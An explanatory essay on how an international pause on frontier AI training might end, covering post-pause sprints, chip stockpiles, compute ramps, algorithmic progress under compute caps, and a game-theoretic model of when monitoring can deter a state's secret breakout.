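# Staged resumption and chip stockpile caps: terms to prevent a sprint when an AI pause ends

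## What is a post-pause sprint, and which terms are meant to prevent one?

A post-pause sprint is a burst of AI training at the end of an agreed halt, using resources that a developer or government built up during the halt. The idea comes from debates about an international pause, an agreement under which countries, in most versions the United States and China, would stop training more capable frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of the day) but keep using the models they already have. As of December 2026, no such pause is in force. The literature consists of proposals and modeling, and most writers have focused on the restrictions. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that they have given much less attention to how the restrictions would end.

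Suppose two rivals, each with 100,000 top-grade AI chips, agree to stop training for two years. One buys no more chips. The other keeps buying chips and finishing data centres, which the agreement allows because people still want to use the existing models. Its stock doubles every six months, the rate that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes in an economic model of pause agreements. When the pause expires, the buyer has 1.6 million chips. Without having broken any rule, it could then finish in under six days a training run that would take its rival ninety.

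The problem would remain even if both rivals had bought chips at that rate, because each could train sixteen times faster than on the day they stopped and would have to consider that the other might start first. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of one pause proposal, describes how a party that fears a rival's secret dash has a reason to dash first.

### The main proposals

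The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready, so their plan has to include an end to the delay from the start.

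Accounts of Plan A use "pause" for different things. Semafor describes a stop in frontier development lasting a couple of years. Gan dates the deal to 2029, the pause to 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the restart to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says that in the early 2030s companies go on training new models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.

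Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter design in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty for a halt that could last for decades, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Finke starts from a treaty of roughly this kind and studies how it would end, comparing the termination clauses of eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements. Gan examines how long a country would have to respond if the other country cheated. This connects the ending of a pause to the literature on verification, which includes a 2023 study by Baker that adapts nuclear inspection practice to AI.

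### Training, inference and the units that measure them

All of these proposals regulate compute, which Gan defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. A laboratory uses compute to serve customers, for research that makes models more capable, and for research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a chip is unavailable for the others while it is used for one.

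Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

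FLOP measure a quantity of work. To measure how fast a stock of chips can do that work, treaty drafters count in H100-equivalents, because chips differ in speed. One unit equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which the draft puts at 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, sixteen such chips would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. A hundred thousand could do the larger run in under three hours, though real training runs slower than the rated speed. A stockpile therefore matters at the end of a pause even if nobody has trained anything on it, because more chips can finish a large run sooner.

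A pause stops training and permits inference, but the same chips can do both. Under the Scher draft, inspectors would check what monitored chips are doing, and a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These rules limit how chips are used but leave open how many a country may own, so a fleet that serves customers can turn to training on the day the rules lapse. A large fleet would not be evidence of bad faith, because an honest party and one preparing to sprint would build much the same things. Semafor's writer argues that today's models could already feed years of economic growth if there were enough data centres to run them, so an honest party would have good commercial reasons to build throughout a pause.

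Besides adding chips, developers learn to do more with each calculation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Some advances bring larger savings, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the average rate, two years of progress cut it by a factor of nine. If the rival that kept buying chips in the example had also privately improved its algorithms at that rate, its sixteenfold hardware gain would be equivalent to a gain of about 144-fold. That figure is probably too high, because the historical trend comes from years in which researchers could test ideas on ever larger models, and AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that scale itself unlocks some of the improvements.

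### What builds up during a pause

The accumulated potential is usually called overhang, meaning the extra capability that a developer could reach quickly if the limits were lifted. Forethought calls it "dry tinder". Whether capability would leap is disputed, and AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that there are none. The resources that could make a leap possible are easier to identify.

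Chips are the most visible. Plan A would deliberately let the stock of chips grow, on the grounds that larger models running on more hardware are easier to keep safe than smaller models built on cleverer algorithms. Using the AI Futures Project's own growth rates, Forethought calculates that total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The early growth, roughly fivefold a year, is a little faster than the fourfold a year that Gan assumes.

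Stockpiled chips cannot train a frontier model without a building, a network that joins them into one machine, cooling, and a great deal of electricity. A finished cluster with power already connected is therefore a separate asset, which saves construction time in a sprint. Finke, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre at twelve months, and the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre at about four months.

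Algorithmic advances can also accumulate during a pause, though less visibly than chips. If research continues in secret, the side with the better laboratory gains a lead that satellites can't detect. Plan A would require companies to publish their methods, and a joint body would then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that this would create a public collection of banned methods, all of which a defector could put into practice almost at once.

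Training data would also accumulate. Better data improves models even without more compute, which is one reason Finke thinks a limit on training compute alone would slow AI progress without stopping it. Permitted use of existing models would add to this data, because chatbots record how people use them and capable systems can generate training material for their successors. The Scher draft includes data curation and generation among the frontier development methods it would control, but none of the four families of terms below mainly targets prepared data.

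### Three ways a pause can end

A pause may run to a date fixed in advance. Finke argues that a fixed date is feasible, that anyone can verify when it has come, and that earlier treaties offer good precedent for it. But developers would also know when to be ready. Those confident that governments will not renew the agreement can spend its last years preparing for a burst of work, and the parties might then have to widen the restrictions to cover the preparations. Finke still recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, because a new organisation could use that time to work out the conditions for resuming safely.

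The parties may instead agree to lift the limits early because they judge that the pause has done its job. Scher and colleagues suggest that this judgement could rest on factors such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Finke separates relaxation, in which the parties raise the limit on training compute, from termination, in which they end the agreement. The distinction matters for sprints because parties that are still cooperating can raise the limit gradually, whereas repealing the agreement in one step would release everything that had built up, as an unmanaged expiry would.

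Collapse covers cases where one party leaves or cheats while the other still wants the pause. A party may withdraw openly, which Finke would allow in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases that period on the four months it takes to build a data centre, since the signatories would need about that long to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. A party may also begin a breakout, resuming capability work without notice while the other complies. The important measure is then catch-up time, the months a lagging party would need to draw level with the paused leader. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. The complying side's response window, the time it has to detect the breakout and respond, is shorter than the catch-up time because any response takes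 time to put into effect.

These endings are not always distinct. A party that expects no renewal has some reason to leave a few months before the expiry date, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to leave even earlier. Which safeguards are worth having still depends on how the pause ends, because the parties can keep following rules after an agreed ending, but no promise binds anyone after a collapse. What happens then depends on which chips and data centres exist, where they are, and who can switch them off.

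### Four families of terms

A compute ramp is a schedule that raises the limit on training compute in steps after a pause. Finke envisages ending a pause through a series of such increases, and AI Impacts recommends raising the limit gradually rather than removing it all at once. A ramp stops owners of accumulated chips and clusters from using them for a single enormous run, although a larger fleet can still carry out more experiments below the limit. It handles algorithmic progress poorly, because after two years of progress at the historical rate, a run at an unchanged limit would achieve what once took nine times the compute. A ramp suits a pause that expires on schedule or is lifted by agreement, but it has no force if the pause collapses, because it depends on continued compliance.

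Stockpile caps limit the chips that each party may hold, in use or in storage. They apply during the pause, so they shrink the potential sprint under all three endings, including collapse. They do not limit algorithms or data, and they leave a capped country with fewer chips for serving its public and for safety research. Forethought leans towards an early halt to new chips and chip factories, partly because governments can add hardware later, while few would agree to destroy it. Plan A also includes cold storage, a reserve of chips that each side would keep if the deal broke down.

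Limits on pre-built clusters restrict finished data centres with power connected. A party without one must spend months building before it can sprint, whether the pause expires on schedule or collapses. If the parties agree to lift the pause, they can relax the limit in stages. Plan A instead permits construction but makes the new sites easy for the other side to disable or destroy, which Forethought calls mutually assured compute destruction. This safeguard is designed for a collapse, and it works only if the wronged party detects the violation quickly and carries out the threat.

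Shared safety research reduces the motive to sprint. In Gan's model, both sides keep working on safety during the pause and let each other verify it, which makes cooperation worth more to each and a breakout less attractive. Safety knowledge also lowers the danger of every stronger model that follows, so some of the benefit would remain if the pause collapsed, though the research would not physically slow a party that had decided to sprint. It contributes most directly to lifting the pause by agreement, because the parties could not judge that resuming had become safe without the results. Publishing capability research, as Plan A requires, is a different measure. It keeps either side from building a private lead in algorithms, but it also creates the public store of banned techniques that Forethought warns about.

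## Would AI capability jump when a pause is lifted?

Stockpiled chips and unused algorithms are dangerous only if a developer can quickly use them to build more capable AI once a pause ends. Nobody has yet lifted an AI pause, so all the evidence on whether developers could do this is indirect.

### Two models of resumed progress

*Cruxes for overhang*, from the research project AI Impacts, compares two deliberately simple models. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying curve that a pause hides but does not change. A developer that resumes after a two-year pause quickly reaches the level it would have reached without stopping, so two years of progress arrive almost at once. In what might be called the delay model, the developer continues at the old rate from where it stopped and stays two years behind permanently. If this model is right, there would be no sprint to prevent, and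 stockpiled chips would give their owner little advantage.

Suppose someone had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, five years before OpenAI released that model. If the result had been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute accounts for most AI progress, and a paused developer with a large new stock of chips could improve its models suddenly. If it had been much worse, researchers must have learned something in those five years that more chips could not replace.

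AI Impacts thinks the truth lies between the two models but does not claim to know where. Its main argument against full catch-up is that developers learn from smaller training runs, so a team would do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Progress also helps produce further progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for larger runs, and AI tools speed up research. A frontier laboratory also attracts skilled people and gets data from its users. A developer that has paused misses some of these benefits, which makes a return to the old curve less likely.

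How much a developer misses during a pause depends on its terms. If people go on using existing models, the developer still gets revenue, data and help with research, though these grow more slowly than they would with better models. But a compliant developer gains no experience with ever-larger training runs.

AI Impacts therefore concludes that a sprint can happen only if the limit is suddenly lifted or evaded and developers can largely catch up. A compute ramp addresses the first condition, while stockpile caps and limits on pre-built clusters address the second. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. A government might let the policy expire, repeal it after a rival's breakthrough, or lose a court case over it. These examples mostly concern domestic regulation, but an agreement between rival states can also collapse if just one side decides to leave.

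### A formal middle case

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out an intermediate case. In its model, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the laboratory is training. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. The pace available at any given capability therefore doubles every year.

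A laboratory that pauses at the start still has to do the research it skipped, but it resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped. In the companion paper on pause agreements, Gan reports that after a 36-month pause the leader reaches the final milestone at month 39.6. The formula behind that result also gives the figures for shorter pauses.

| Length of pause | Months from restart to final milestone | Date of final milestone |
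|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Month 18 |
| 12 months | 11.2 | Month 23.2 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | Month 30.5 |
| 36 months | 3.6 | Month 39.6 |

After a three-year pause, the laboratory makes the same progress five times as fast, but still finishes more than 21 months later than it would have without stopping. The level of capability never returns to the old curve within the period modelled, but progress is far faster after the restart than before the pause. The rate is what matters for a rival trying to respond, or for a safety researcher trying to test each new model before the next one appears.

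The whole effect comes from the growth of compute during the pause. If the stock of chips stayed constant, the laboratory would repeat its original path, delayed by the length of the pause, as in the delay model. The six-month doubling time is an assumption, and I would not read the table as a forecast. The model probably overstates the sprint because it assumes that a laboratory needs no practice on intermediate runs. It also understates the sprint because it leaves out gains from algorithms that the laboratory or others develop while training is stopped.

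Gan finds that, even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory would later spend less time at each dangerous level. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the probability. This assumes that the danger of an advance depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. If quick advances are more dangerous per step, the benefit can vanish, which Gan identifies as the core of the worry about overhang. AI Impacts leans towards that worry, arguing that time for safety work is most valuable close to dangerous capabilities, when researchers have the most informative models to study.

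### The search for precedents

If technologies normally caught up after an interruption, we would expect to see it in cases other than AI. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, looked for examples in several hundred graphs from two sources. These were the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's average cost and output over time, and AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of sudden progress.

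AI Impacts looked for technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown rapidly back to the trend. It counted a case only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs, such as chips for AI or engines for cars, had driven the recovery. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

It found one case, the land speed record, in which an outside cause halted progress and growth was faster afterwards. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant gains did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record for the first time in 1963, and two years of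 very rapid gains followed. An earlier study, AI Impacts (2019), calculated that the record's rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year with the jet cars of 1964 and 1965.

Even in this case, the land speed record did not quite catch up to its pre-war trend, and another pause followed. After an earlier interruption, the record resumed growing at its old rate. Land speed records also attract little money, and AI Impacts suggests that someone might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner if more had been at stake.

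Progress in optical cables paused and then returned to trend, which looks more like overhang, but the pause happened because engineers needed to make three changes at once to reach the next generation of cable. Progress in particle accelerators stopped and started for similar reasons. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was a ban that ended completely, but AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs before and after it. People drank less after the ban than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

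The search therefore found one partial case and no complete ones. This is weaker evidence against catch-up than "one in several hundred" suggests, because most of those graphs show no outside interruption. The relevant comparison is with technologies that stopped for outside reasons while their inputs kept improving, and AI Impacts does not say how many of those it found. The search also covered only technologies, not arms limits such as the interwar naval treaties. I think it is good evidence that catch-up is not the default, but weak evidence about a case in which the key input keeps growing fast.

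AI Impacts offers some explanations for the rarity, and some apply to AI better than others. One is that temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to strict rules. Scientists halted all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, and replaced the halt with detailed guidelines a year later. This tendency makes a sudden lifting less likely, but it doesn't help predict what would follow one. Another explanation is that a ban can drive investors and skilled staff elsewhere. This would matter less in a pause that let companies keep selling their current models, and governments worried about a rival could fund the work themselves.

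### Chips that improve regardless

I think the best objection to the search is in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts post. The reader argued that the bottleneck for many technologies is research into the technology itself, so stopping the research stops all progress. AI's bottleneck may instead be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

AI Impacts partly anticipated this. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so a pause would weaken the demand that funds better chips. Jet engines, by contrast, improved regardless of what happened to the land speed record, because car racing accounts for almost none of their market. On this argument, AI chips would improve more slowly during a pause, so the sprint afterwards would be smaller.

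The strength of the reply depends on who buys the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing faster than the world total, so the share outside the leading laboratories may have shrunk since. Still, much of the demand for chips comes from work that a training pause would not forbid, and serving existing models would add more. A pause that permits inference therefore leaves the chip industry most of its customers, and the reader's objection largely stands.

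Compute would not necessarily jump on the day a pause ended. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, so a developer trying to sprint would depend on hardware and data centres that already existed.

### What a cap on compute does to algorithms

The other half of overhang is algorithmic, and it depends on whether researchers could keep making training more efficient under a compute limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past advances needed. It lists 36 innovations used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. All came from two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or from their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett used the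 original research paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

The amounts of compute were often tiny. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at its rated speed could do that much arithmetic in about eleven hours. The total is 1/250 of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin requiring approval for a training run. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, because they computed the same result more efficiently and could be tested without a full training run.

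Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under caps on total operations or on hardware. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would probably need support from other measures, such as legal restrictions. He also expected chip export controls to do little to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for it.

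These figures may be too optimistic about research under a cap. The papers leave out failed experiments, and later researchers often used far more compute to confirm that an idea worked at scale. The list also excludes secret advances at the leading companies and everything done after pre-training. However, researchers under a cap would try to use less compute, so smaller experiments might have been enough for some of the half that a cap would have ruled out. But compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median compute would be around 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware about a thousand H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

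A count of innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the innovations improved training efficiency, and reached a more hopeful conclusion about limits on compute. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from the literature for changes they could not test still left the total below a hundredfold at small scale.

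Most of the missing gain seemed to come from changes that pay off more as training runs get larger. In a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, gives the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. If that is right, limiting the size of training runs would also limit much of the benefit of better algorithms. It would make the best ideas harder to recognise too, since they may look ordinary in a small test.

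The team extrapolated a long way from models of at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve with scale, on which there is little published work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated efficiency gains of four- to fivefold a year from the capabilities of Meta's early Llama models, with confidence intervals running from little or no gain to tenfold. There was too little data to test whether gains were the same at every scale, so the paper assumed they were.

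A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, two years of private research would be equivalent to a little over twice the compute, compared with nine times at the usual threefold annual rate. A party that also had sixteen times as many chips would start a sprint with an effective advantage of about 37-fold instead of 144-fold. The 1.5-fold rate comes from very small runs, so a developer paused at the frontier would probably gain somewhat more.

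The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Both discuss the transformer, which researchers developed with very little compute but which became enormously valuable only when others applied it at scale. During a pause, a country with a capped stock of chips could still collect promising methods, but much of their value would be out of reach until larger runs were legal. That would hold capability down while the limit lasted and add to the jump when it was lifted. A country that sprinted would first have to find out which methods work at scale, and each test would take time and chips. A cap on chips would slow this testing but would not stop the methods from accumulating.

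## Why does a growing stock of chips make a pause less stable over time?

A country that secretly resumes training in the second year of a pause has more chips than it would have had in the first, so it overtakes a complying rival sooner. Inspectors who would have raised the alarm in time at the start may now raise it too late. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* to find how long two governments would keep preferring the pause to a race. With illustrative inputs, the answer is just under 19 months.

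### How a follower catches up

Gan models a leading country and a follower, and places their AI on a scale from 0 (automated software engineering) to 1 (the final milestone). The leader pauses at 0, with the follower six months behind.

The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for domestic regulation, describes two ways this happens between the United States and China. Chinese developers use algorithms that American laboratories discovered, and they train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. If L is the leader's capability and F the follower's, Gan's equation for the follower's speed is:

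dF/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F) + δ · (L − F)

The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is a, and e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity as chips accumulate. The factor φ(F) is the speedup from using better models in research, and it is ten times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity again doubles every year. The term after the plus sign is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

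Diffusion therefore fades as the follower gets close, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the number of months it needed to reach a halted leader would be:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is initially closing it at 16.7 points a month, the rate implied by a six-month lag. If diffusion contributes 13.3 of those points and the follower's own research contributes 3.4, then u is 3.9 and δ is 13.3 percent. The time to catch up is ln(1 + u)/δ = 1.59/0.133, or about 12 months. The follower closes 69 points in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six. A leader with a six-month lead can therefore stop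 for a year before it loses first place.

Gan derived these proportions by taking the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time as given and solving for the amount of diffusion consistent with both. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Nobody has measured diffusion's share of that progress. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

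### Why the time shrinks while the gap stays the same

While both sides comply, the gap in the example stays at 100 points, but the follower's chips keep accumulating and its potential research speed doubles every year. After one year, u has halved, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months. After two years, it gives about 5.1 months. Gan's simulation, which also lets research accelerate during the catch-up, gives a slightly slower decline, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

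An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change over those two years. Gan concludes that the visible gap is a poor guide to how long a country has to respond, and proves that catch-up time falls towards zero as long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing. Gan assumes that extra chips don't speed up diffusion, but distilling a rival's model takes compute, so catch-up time might fall faster in practice.

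Growth also makes a breakout easier to hide. In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late can retrace the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute, whereas an immediate start would have taken half. The programme is the same size but uses a much smaller share of the fleet.

An agreement that promises detection within a fixed time would therefore weaken even if its terms stayed the same. Suppose a 24-month pause has inspections designed to catch a breakout within a year, which roughly matches the follower's catch-up time at the start. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the detection. Gan suggests shortening the detection deadline as the pause goes on. The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus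 the delay in restarting.

*AI breakout time* cites the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a precedent for building an AI pause around how long cheating would take. The deal's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium kept the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb from shrinking. A pause that lets both sides keep buying chips has no equivalent limit, so the time needed to cheat could shrink as their stocks grow.

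### What monitoring must achieve, and what it may cost

Catch-up time shows when a response would come too late. Whether governments would comply with a pause until then depends on what they gain from cheating, which Gan models with a simple game. At each review date, both governments choose whether to pause or secretly advance. Each country values surviving at 1 and controlling the outcome at 4, with control split equally if both advance or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

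| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

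Monitoring lowers the expected payoff from cheating because a country that cheats may lose its advantage. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. If a finding arrives within the response window, w, the complying country restarts and the cheating country's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, the payoff of a race. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw).

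A country considering cheating compares two gains over the racing payoff: a certain 1.5 from complying and 2.2 from a successful breakout. Cheating is unattractive if its chance of success is at most 1.5/2.2, or about 68 percent. The level of monitoring, m, times the window, w, must therefore be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, the temptation to break out. The minimum level of monitoring is ξ/w, so if the window halves, monitoring has to double.

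At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, inspectors would need a detection rate of at least 0.032 a month to remove the incentive to cheat. At that rate, they would take an average of 31 months to discover a breakout and would discover only about a third of breakouts in time. So a government whose rival cheated anyway would probably lose its lead.

Monitoring also costs each country 27 for every unit of m, the monitoring rate in findings a month. A country would refuse an agreement that cost more than the 1.5 it gains over racing, so the highest rate either will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 divided by the unrounded rate). Once the follower could catch up faster than that, no level of monitoring would be both effective and acceptable.

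| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum monitoring (findings per month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but after paying for them each government would have a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could expect from a race. Even before month 18.9, racing remains a stable outcome of the game, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Gan's date of month 18.9 is therefore the latest point at which cooperation is possible, and governments might fail to cooperate much sooner.

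Governments might also want more protection than the minimum. Holding a breakout's chance of success to 50 percent would take 0.693/w findings a month. At the highest cost both sides accept, that requires a window of about 12.5 months, slightly longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day. On Gan's numbers, two governments could therefore remove the incentive to cheat at a cost both accept, but they would have less than a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat in time.

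### What moves the date

Of the inputs Gan varies, monitoring cost has the largest effect, followed by compute growth and the delay before a restart.

| Change to the baseline | Last month at which both sides would comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
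| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, because the window shrinks slowly and has to start from a higher level. Governments could easily recover some of that time by deciding beforehand who can order a restart and on what evidence. The length of the takeoff, Gan's term for the stretch between the two ends of the capability scale, hardly affects the date, because a longer takeoff leaves the follower's early catch-up almost unchanged. Verified safety research by both sides would extend the agreement, and a rival closer to the leader in computing power would shorten it.

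The six-month doubling time comes from the compute that developers use to train models, which has doubled about twice a year since the early 2010s. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a country's stock of chips, because developers can also enlarge a run by devoting more of their chips to it or running it for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled only about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, Gan's equations would put the last workable date at roughly month 26 to 30, depending on how one refits the follower.

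However, Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In Gan's scenario, AI systems already do much of the engineering, so the number of agents a country can run may be the better measure of its research capacity. If so, the fourfold annual growth that Gan assumes is about right.

How quickly the follower could catch up in a breakout depends on its own growth, because the leader is standing still. Gan assumes that both countries' research capacity grows equally fast, which may be generous to China. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to limit Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen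 catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 13.3, and the added time would increase as the pause went on.

### A restart date that comes before the follower can catch up

Under Gan's condition for keeping the lead, a complying leader stays exposed until it has detected the breakout and restarted, or until the pause ends on schedule, whichever comes first. If the pause ends on schedule before the follower could catch up, the leader restarts while still ahead, even if neither it nor the inspectors detected the breakout.

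A 12-month pause meets this condition throughout, since a follower that cheats on the first day would only just catch up when the leader restarts. In a 24-month pause, the leader depends on detection until about month 16 or 17, when the time remaining falls below the catch-up time. In a 36-month pause, it depends on detection until month 31.8, which is also why halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement only to that month. After that, the scheduled restart protects the leader without detection, and Gan's game no longer applies.

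Combined with the monitoring result, this suggests a maximum length for a fixed-term pause. Monitoring can deter a breakout until month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. If the pause is due to end less than 6.89 months after that, the restart date protects the leader for the rest of the pause. On the baseline numbers, the longest pause protected throughout would last a little under 26 months. This is a rough guide to the trade-off, because Gan doesn't calculate the figure and the game's payoffs don't account for a breakout that a scheduled restart interrupts.

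The protection disappears if governments renew the pause, because a secret programme begun in the first term would continue into the next while the leader remained paused. Negotiators who want the option of renewal would need inspectors to confirm before each extension that no breakout is under way. Even an early restart would need a compute ramp to control the chips both sides had accumulated by then.

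Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any of these limits. The AI Futures Project says it proposed mutually assured compute destruction because compute would build up during a long agreement. Destroying a violator's data centres would cut short a breakout without the leader having to win a race, so it could work even if the window were too short for Gan's game.

### What a freeze on compute would do

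Gan's proof that catch-up time keeps falling depends on the follower's research capacity growing. If that growth stopped, the proof would fail, and catch-up time might stop falling. The condition therefore suggests freezing compute, though Gan does not propose it.

As a rough estimate from the published parameters, freezing the follower's research capacity on the first day of the pause would hold its catch-up time at about 15 months. Freezing it at month 12, after compute had quadrupled, would hold the catch-up time at about 10 months. Both are well above the 6.89 months that cooperation requires, so a pause could in principle continue indefinitely without monitoring becoming unaffordable.

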